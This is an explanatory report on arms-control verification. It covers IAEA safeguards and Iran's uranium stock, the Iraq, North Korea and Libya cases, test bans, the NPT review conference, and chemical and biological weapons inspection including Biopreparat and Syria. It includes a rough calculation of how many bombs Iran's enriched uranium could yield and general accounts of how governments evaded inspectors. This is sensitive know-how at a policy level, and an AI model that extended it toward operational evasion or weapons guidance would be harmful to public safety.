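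The agency's inspectors count and weigh material, take samples, and wipe surfaces with cloths that a laboratory can test for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. If they find a serious problem, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can declare the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. A binding decision there needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The five permanent members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so each can veto punishment of a friendly government.

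Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly visited only sites where governments had declared nuclear material. Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that such inspections could miss activity elsewhere in a country, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. More than 140 states now apply the protocol, but it is voluntary. The IAEA says that unless Iran applies it, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no hidden nuclear material.

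### How many bombs could Iran's uranium make?

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. In significant quantities, the verified amount comes to

432.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 259.7 kg of uranium-235

259.7 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.4

or enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA does the same calculation the other way round when it says that about 42 kg of 60 percent uranium is theoretically enough for one bomb, a figure given by Fortune (2025).

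This is a rough figure. It treats all the uranium as if it were enriched to the full 60 percent, and enriching it further would leave some of the uranium-235 in the waste. But a skilled designer might need less than 25 kg.

Uranium enriched to 60 percent is close to weapons grade because the centrifuges have already removed nearly all the uranium-238. To get 25 kg of uranium-235, a country would need about 3,500 kg of natural uranium, 42 kg of 60 percent uranium or 28 kg of 90 percent uranium. Iran would still need working centrifuges to enrich its uranium from 60 to 90 percent, and would then have to turn it into metal and build a device around it.

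### Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran

| Country | What exposed it | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 | Disarmament under UN supervision | No bomb |
| North Korea | IAEA samples in 1992 | A negotiated freeze, then UN sanctions from 2006 | Announced its exit in 2003; six nuclear tests |
| Libya | American and British intelligence | Secret talks in 2003 | Gave up its equipment |
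| Iran | An exile group in 2002 | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, then bombing in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb; most sites closed to inspectors |

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site. The scientists used large electromagnetic separators, a 1940s technology that most Western experts considered obsolete. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors gained the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks taking the separators away while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads.

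Iraq had also begun a crash plan in 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors checked that fuel only about every six months, so they might not have noticed in time. The war stopped the plan, and the UN inspections that followed removed what was left of the programme.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's own scientists found from samples taken at the plant that it had done so several times, so it could have more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

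Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, again announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had given the rest in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The freeze probably delayed its plutonium production by eight years, but finding the breach early did not prevent a bomb.

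Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. IAEA inspectors visited Libya's declared research reactor but did not discover the purchases. British and American intelligence services discovered them, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments because it wanted an end to sanctions. That December it renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and American aircraft later flew out the most sensitive equipment. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had made that decision. North Korean officials have often cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

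Iran's case has lasted longest. An exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work, then imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. The 2015 deal between Iran and six other governments suspended the sanctions. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. Inspectors also gained more access than the NPT requires. According to the IAEA (2025), they could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day on request, and they continuously monitored Iran's stored centrifuges.

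While the 2015 nuclear deal was in full effect, the IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. Iran might have broken the limits anyway, but the order of events makes the American exit the more likely cause.

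The IAEA had meanwhile spent years asking about uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The UN sanctions returned that September under an unusual clause in the resolution that had endorsed the 2015 deal. Any government in the deal other than Iran could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would then return unless the council voted to keep them suspended. Because that vote was on continuing the relief, a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the clause, although Russia and China deny that the three had the right to do so.

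In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, but the agency had no access to Iran's other declared sites and no information about them. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency thinks more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent remains at one site.

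The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral, so new council action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that his country would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

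The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also left the agency unable to tell where the uranium is. Before the attacks, inspectors knew the size of Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to within a few kilograms. Governments now have to rely mostly on satellites and spies for that information.

Iran's refusal also illustrates the transparency-security trade-off, since anyone who inspects a bombed plant learns what the bombs missed. In May 2025, two inspectors at Fordow mistakenly took pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna. The IAEA returned them within two weeks and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Less than a month later, American aircraft bombed Fordow. There is no public evidence that the pages helped the attackers, but Iran barred both inspectors.

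Routine safeguards produced the first firm evidence of cheating only in North Korea. They are better at showing that a country has not taken nuclear material from its declared plants than at finding hidden ones. The outcome after discovery depended mainly on power and politics. Iraq had just lost a war, Libya wanted trade, and North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery and count on some protection from China.

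### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Of the four that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, only North Korea ever joined the treaty.

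South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It secretly made six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia by 1996.

We can't credit the NPT with the whole gap between nine and 25. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he warned about what might happen if governments did nothing. Many of the countries people worried about in the 1960s were American allies, such as West Germany and Japan, which could rely on American weapons for protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s. The treaty probably made this easier, because both governments had already promised not to build a bomb. The statistical studies discussed earlier also suggest, though not conclusively,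 that membership reduced the risk.

Regional treaties go further than the NPT because they also ban other countries' nuclear weapons from their members' land. These treaties have created five nuclear-weapon-free zones, which cover Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. The nuclear-weapon states can join protocols promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members. The United States has not ratified the protocols for Africa, Central Asia and the South Pacific, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

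Most nuclear-weapon-free zones are in regions where few governments wanted a bomb, so the zones may have had little to prevent. Latin America is a partial exception. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, but civilian governments opened them to each other's inspectors in 1991, and the regional treaty took full effect in both countries in 1994. NPT members have called for a similar zone in the Middle East since 1995, without success.

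### Limits on testing

The United States and the Soviet Union said they would observe the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure a test's yield from far away. Seismologists estimate yield from the magnitude of the shock the explosion sends through the ground. As a rule of thumb, magnitude rises by about 0.75 when the yield rises tenfold.

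The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet test registered a higher magnitude than an American one of the same yield. If analysts underestimate this difference by 0.3 magnitude units, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would then appear to be about 380 kilotons.

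In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought the Soviet Union was complying. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and a 1990 protocol made such measurements part of the treaty. The limit soon mattered much less, because the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

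The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It allows "subcritical" experiments, in which scientists compress nuclear material with ordinary explosives but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Its monitoring network is designed to have 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that listen for explosions underwater, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 that collect radioactive particles, supported by 16 laboratories. Analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake using seismic data, and radioactive gases or particles can show that the explosion was nuclear.

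In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton, and a station in Canada later picked up matching traces of radioactive xenon. A much smaller explosion could still escape notice, particularly inside a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The United States has accused China of secretly carrying out such a test in 2020, which China denies. On-site inspections could help settle the dispute if the treaty were in force.

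The treaty still needs nine more ratifications to take effect. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, opponents argued that very small tests would escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test to keep its weapons reliable. Some other holdouts are waiting for a rival to ratify first, as Pakistan is waiting for India.

Even so, testing has almost stopped. Between 1945 and 1996, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, or about 40 a year. Since the treaty opened for signature, the only known nuclear explosions have been tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea, the latest in September 2017.

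France and China are better evidence that the treaty had an effect than the Soviet Union and the United States, which had stopped testing before it existed. Both France and China carried out a last series of tests as the negotiations neared their end, stopped in 1996 and then signed the treaty, though China has not ratified it. China had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it had more to learn from further testing than the countries that had stopped before it.

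The halt became less certain in October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. On 5 November Vladimir Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations, and his defence minister said the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya could be ready at short notice. Russia's stated policy is to test only if the United States does so first. In May 2026 diplomats at the NPT's review conference were still discussing a resumption of testing by the United States, Russia or China as a future risk.

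### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, as did those in 2015 and 2022. Members last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The main dispute was about Iran. According to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward and called a third failure "disastrous". In an interview with Kommersant, the head of the Russian delegation,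 Andrei Belousov, blamed American and Israeli actions, among other things.

Negotiators had already removed much of the draft's content, including concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a call for American and Russian talks on a successor to New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Agreement on what remained would therefore have changed little. Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because each of the last three broke down over one.

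A failed conference does not change anyone's duties under the NPT, and no country since North Korea has announced that it is leaving. The greater risk is that members will be less willing to support inspections and sanctions if they no longer think the treaty is fair.

### Have the nuclear states kept their side of the bargain?

Many countries without nuclear weapons think the five have broken their promise to disarm. The Arms Control Association made this case in a statement to the conference. New START has expired without a replacement, China is expanding its arsenal, and France has said it will enlarge its own. The five are not negotiating disarmament with one another, and all are spending heavily to modernise their forces.

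The nuclear-weapon states answer that the NPT requires them to negotiate in good faith but sets no deadline for getting rid of their weapons. The United States and Russia point to their large cuts since the Cold War. China says those two must cut much more before it joins them. The United States, Britain and France also argue that disarmament has to wait until the world is safer, and that their weapons protect allies who might otherwise build their own.

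The argument about allies is reasonable, because many of the countries that gave up on a bomb had American protection. The past cuts are a weaker defence now that some of the five are adding warheads. The International Court of Justice also read the duty to negotiate disarmament more strictly than the five do. It held unanimously in a 1996 advisory opinion that states must bring these negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them.

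It is less clear that disarmament by the five would stop other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. North Korea and Libya continued their programmes through the 1990s, when the American and Russian arsenals were shrinking quickly, and both faced more immediate enemies. The lack of disarmament has had a clearer effect on inspections. Brazil, which enriches uranium and is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has refused to sign the Additional Protocol until the nuclear-weapon states make more progress on disarmament.

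### What the nuclear ban treaty has changed

Other governments, frustrated with the five recognized nuclear powers, wrote a treaty without them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans its members from making, testing, holding, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 parties and another 26 signatories.

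None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither has any NATO member, so it has not eliminated any warheads. Nearly all its parties had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining required little change from most of them. In 2022 the parties decided that a nuclear-armed state that joined would have up to ten years to destroy its weapons, but no such state has shown any interest.

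The treaty has done more for people harmed by nuclear weapons. Members must help victims of nuclear use and testing in their territory and take steps to clean up contaminated land. The NPT requires neither. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear powers tested weapons, are members.

The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding. Its members planned to spend five days on an action plan for the next five years, including help for victims and the clean-up of test sites. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the argument that disarmament should wait for tensions to ease (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). Supporters hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, even to countries that have not signed it. So far, the nuclear-armed states'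 spending and weapons plans show no sign of this.

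## How much does inspection matter for chemical and biological bans?

Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 require every member to give up the whole class of weapon. The two bans differ mainly in how members check on one another. The biological ban has no inspectors, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected factories and weapons depots since 1997.

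Comparing the two bans suggests that inspection helps a ban work but does not guarantee compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from five security agreements that verification is essential, and that its absence has undermined the biological ban. The largest known violation of either ban, the Soviet Union's secret biological programme, fits that conclusion. But Syria joined the chemical ban, hid part of its arsenal from the inspectors and then used chemical weapons again.

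### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may hold germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on a government's purpose, so a laboratory can lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Since 1987 members have also promised to report yearly on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, but for most of that time fewer than half did.

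Only Russia has made a formal complaint to the council. In 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine. Both countries denied this, and only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate alleged use of biological or chemical weapons, but not suspected production. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked him to review the investigation procedures, which have not changed since 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

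The Soviet Union helped write the convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed weapons while openly making drugs and vaccines. The programme, which also included the army's laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime.

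In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line.

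Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Satellites had shown some of the buildings but not the work inside them.

Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner, but in 1972 the Soviet Union still refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, so a ban with inspections was not possible. The United States could accept a treaty it had no way to verify because President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The convention came too late to cause that decision, and it failed to prevent the Soviet programme.

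### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one if someone means to use it to kill or harm people through its toxicity. The negotiators sorted the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and set thresholds for each to decide which factories to watch. The table leaves out some special cases.

| Chemicals | Examples | Government must declare | Routine inspection |
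|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Production, except in research laboratories making under 100 g a year; a country may hold at most 1 tonne in all | All declared production sites |
| Schedule 2: some civilian uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Most plants handling over 1 tonne a year | Most plants handling over 10 tonnes |
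| Schedule 3: made in bulk for industry | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants making over 30 tonnes a year | Plants making over 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and dyes | Plants making over 200 tonnes a year | Some of these plants, chosen partly at random |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must declare a plant that makes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, but the plant does not face routine inspection. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists because water companies and factories use it widely, though attacking people with it is still illegal.

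Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with the declaration and can take samples. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit each site about once every twenty years on average, though the OPCW visits the most sensitive plants more often.

Any member that suspects cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its 41 members. That government may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, a procedure known as managed access.

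No government has requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused government can delay access to the buildings for several days after the team arrives, which may be long enough to move a small stock. The first request will also look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

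The convention's main achievement is the destruction of old stockpiles. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, including about 40,000 tonnes held by Russia and about 28,000 by the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012. OPCW inspectors watched the work at the destruction plants, so other governments did not have to rely on the owners' own reports.

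The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, already wanted to cut them before the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985. In 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop production and reduce each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes, but that agreement never took effect. The convention explains the destruction of the last 5,000 tonnes on each side better than it explains the first cuts.

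### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, less than four weeks after a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. It joined under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes (RTHK, 2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Defence24, *Assad's chemical legacy*), which ships carried away in 2014 for destruction abroad. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

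Inspectors soon found that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons did not match the evidence. Since 2014 they have raised 26 questions about it and settled only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Many of the rest concern large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

A joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that a Syrian aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 OPCW members set up another team, which has attributed six attacks to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State. In its latest report, published in January 2026, the team found that a government helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in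 2016, injuring 35 people. Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Syria still did not complete its declaration.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look for what he had hidden. The inspectors think more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have played a part in the chemical weapons programme, and by May 2026 they had visited more than 20. They found chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. The government has also handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents.

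The search has had setbacks. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The cylinders were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026, and officials said they had been scrapped a month earlier, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The Syrian authorities opened an investigation. In March, the inspectors temporarily left the country because of fighting in the region.

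In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were the same types that Assad's forces had used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In June Syria declared these munitions, another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. In early November another team found what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

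Inspection partly worked under Assad. It removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that his forces could otherwise have used, and none of their later chemical attacks killed as many people as the one on Ghouta. Fear of American air strikes may have contributed to that. Inspectors also recognised within months that the declaration had gaps, but they could not find the missing weapons while the government was hiding them. They gained access only after a revolution overthrew Assad.

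### Poisonings and tear gas

Routine inspections are designed to find chemicals by the tonne and can miss the amount needed for an assassination, which may be less than a gram. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the end of Russia's declared stockpile, attackers used a nerve agent of the Novichok family in Salisbury, England. Their target, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died. Britain blames Russian military intelligence. Russia denies involvement and had never declared any Novichok. OPCW members added these agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

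In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning, and OPCW laboratories confirmed that the poison was another agent of this family. He died in a Russian prison in 2024. In 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded from samples of his remains that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. The OPCW replied that using epibatidine to kill would break the chemical ban whether the toxin was natural or synthetic. It has not reported tests of its own, and Russia rejects the accusation.

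In Ukraine, the evidence mainly concerns CS, a common tear gas. The convention allows police to use it against riots but forbids using it as a method of warfare. This is partly because soldiers under attack cannot tell whether a gas is lethal and may retaliate with something worse. By March 2026, OPCW experts had made three visits at Ukraine's request and confirmed CS in several samples from the battlefield. They did not say who had used it, because the organisation has standing authority to identify attackers only in Syria.

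Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026 and blamed Russian forces. Britain says the OPCW has confirmed that the investigation's methods meet OPCW standards (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Russia calls the accusations groundless and says Ukraine uses chemical agents, including chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War (TASS, *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using the same gas. The presence of the tear gas CS is well established, but the case against Russia depends on evidence that Ukraine and its allies gathered.

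Russia has faced diplomatic consequences but remains a full member of the convention. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

### Can anyone inspect biology?

Chemical inspectors can compare what a plant received with what it made. This method works badly for germs because they multiply. A fast-growing bacterium can double twenty times overnight, turning one cell into about a million. A country can therefore destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a vial afterwards. The fermenters that produce vaccines can also produce weapons, and a small programme might fit into a few rooms.

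From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to some declared sites, chosen at random, and could have investigated suspected violations elsewhere.

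In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no rewording could fix it. The main US objection was that the visits would not catch cheaters. A government could keep weapons work away from declared sites, or hide it behind a real vaccine programme, and a visit that found nothing would give false reassurance. Supporters answered that the visits did not have to prove innocence to be useful, because a cheater would need a cover story that matched its buildings, staff and records every time inspectors came, and a defector's tip could lead to an investigation.

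American officials also raised the transparency-security trade-off, fearing that visits would expose biodefence secrets, since a visitor who learns which diseases a country is preparing for also learns where it is weak. Supporters replied that the draft allowed managed access, which lets a host limit what visitors see. About six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for making bacteria, both for defensive research. Critics of the American decision said such projects would look like violations to other countries unless someone could check them.

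The United States had the largest biotechnology industry and so the most commercial secrets to lose. Supporters of the protocol pointed out that chemical companies faced similar risks and had helped write the rules for their own inspections. The comparison is imperfect because a drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe that an inspector could carry out on a swab. US officials also worried that the protocol would weaken the Australia Group's export controls.

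A visit in January 1991 gives some idea of what biological inspectors can do. After Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts went to four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept them out of some laboratories and argued over access to a chamber for testing explosives that spread germs. At one institute a technician said that staff were working on smallpox, and his superiors contradicted him. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they could not prove it.

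In Iraq, UN inspectors had much wider powers. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, it also admitted that it had put them into weapons.

These cases suggest that inspectors have a reasonable chance of exposing a large programme, which needs tonnes of growth medium, test chambers and many staff. The American objection is much more convincing for small programmes. The 2001 draft gave inspectors far fewer powers than they had in Iraq, so it might have made a programme like Biopreparat harder to hide but still failed to expose it.

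Members have not returned to the 2001 draft. In December 2022 they set up a working group to consider ways of strengthening the convention, including verification. Two years later the group failed to agree even on less contentious proposals to create one body to review new science and another to coordinate technical help. It works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. In November 2026 the ban had 189 members and still had no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

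### Inspection or military value?

Scharre and Lamberth count both bans among the most successful in modern arms control, despite the violations. They think a state's willingness to give up a weapon depends most on the weapon's military value. Many armies have little use for chemical or biological weapons. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, the wind may carry the gas back to the attacker, and accurate explosives usually work better. Germs take days to act and may infect the attacker's own population.

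The value of chemical and biological weapons also depends on the target and on who is judging. Gas is more useful against people who have no masks, as in Syria, and tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench into the open. Soviet planners wanted germ weapons for a major war even though they had thousands of nuclear warheads.

| Case | Inspection | How much the government wanted the weapon | Result |
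|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | None | Little | Gave them up before the treaty |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s–80s | None | Strongly | Cheated on a huge scale |
| US and Russian chemical stockpiles, from 1997 | Inspectors at the destruction plants | Little | Destroyed what they declared |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013–24 | Inspectors, with obstruction | Strongly | Gave up most, hid some, used them again |
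| Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, 1991–2003 | Nearly unlimited powers | Strongly, until it lost the war | Gave them up |

In the first four cases, whether a government cheated can be predicted from what it wanted, but not from whether inspectors were present. This reasoning risks being circular, since cheating is itself evidence that a government wanted a weapon. But Assad had used sarin before he joined the treaty, and Nixon's advisers had told him that germ weapons added little to American security, so the judgement about what each government wanted does not depend entirely on whether it later cheated.

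Inspection better explains how soon other governments learned of violations and how many weapons a reluctant government gave up. Outsiders took about fifteen years to understand Biopreparat, and needed a defector's help, but they saw within months that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Iraq is the main evidence that inspection can disarm a government that wants to keep its weapons, although Iraq had just lost a war and sanctions had cut off most of its oil income.

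## Why have the bans in space and on the seabed mostly held?

Governments secretly broke the biological and chemical bans, but nobody has publicly shown that any country placed a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the ocean floor. The treaties that forbid this have almost no inspections.

### What the treaties forbid

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was the model for the later agreements. Its members promise not to "place in orbit" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or station them on the Moon or anywhere else in space. They also may not build military bases or test weapons on the Moon.

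The treaty leaves wide gaps. A nuclear missile that passes through space on its way to a target is legal because it never enters orbit. Missiles fired from the ground at satellites are legal too. The United States kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on a Pacific island from 1964 to 1975.

Conventional weapons in orbit are also legal. The treaty's preamble mentions peaceful purposes, but none of its articles bans such weapons. On 14 September 2026, US Air Force secretary Troy Meink said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons", the first time it had acknowledged this. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), he did not say whether they strike other satellites or disable them by other means, such as jamming.

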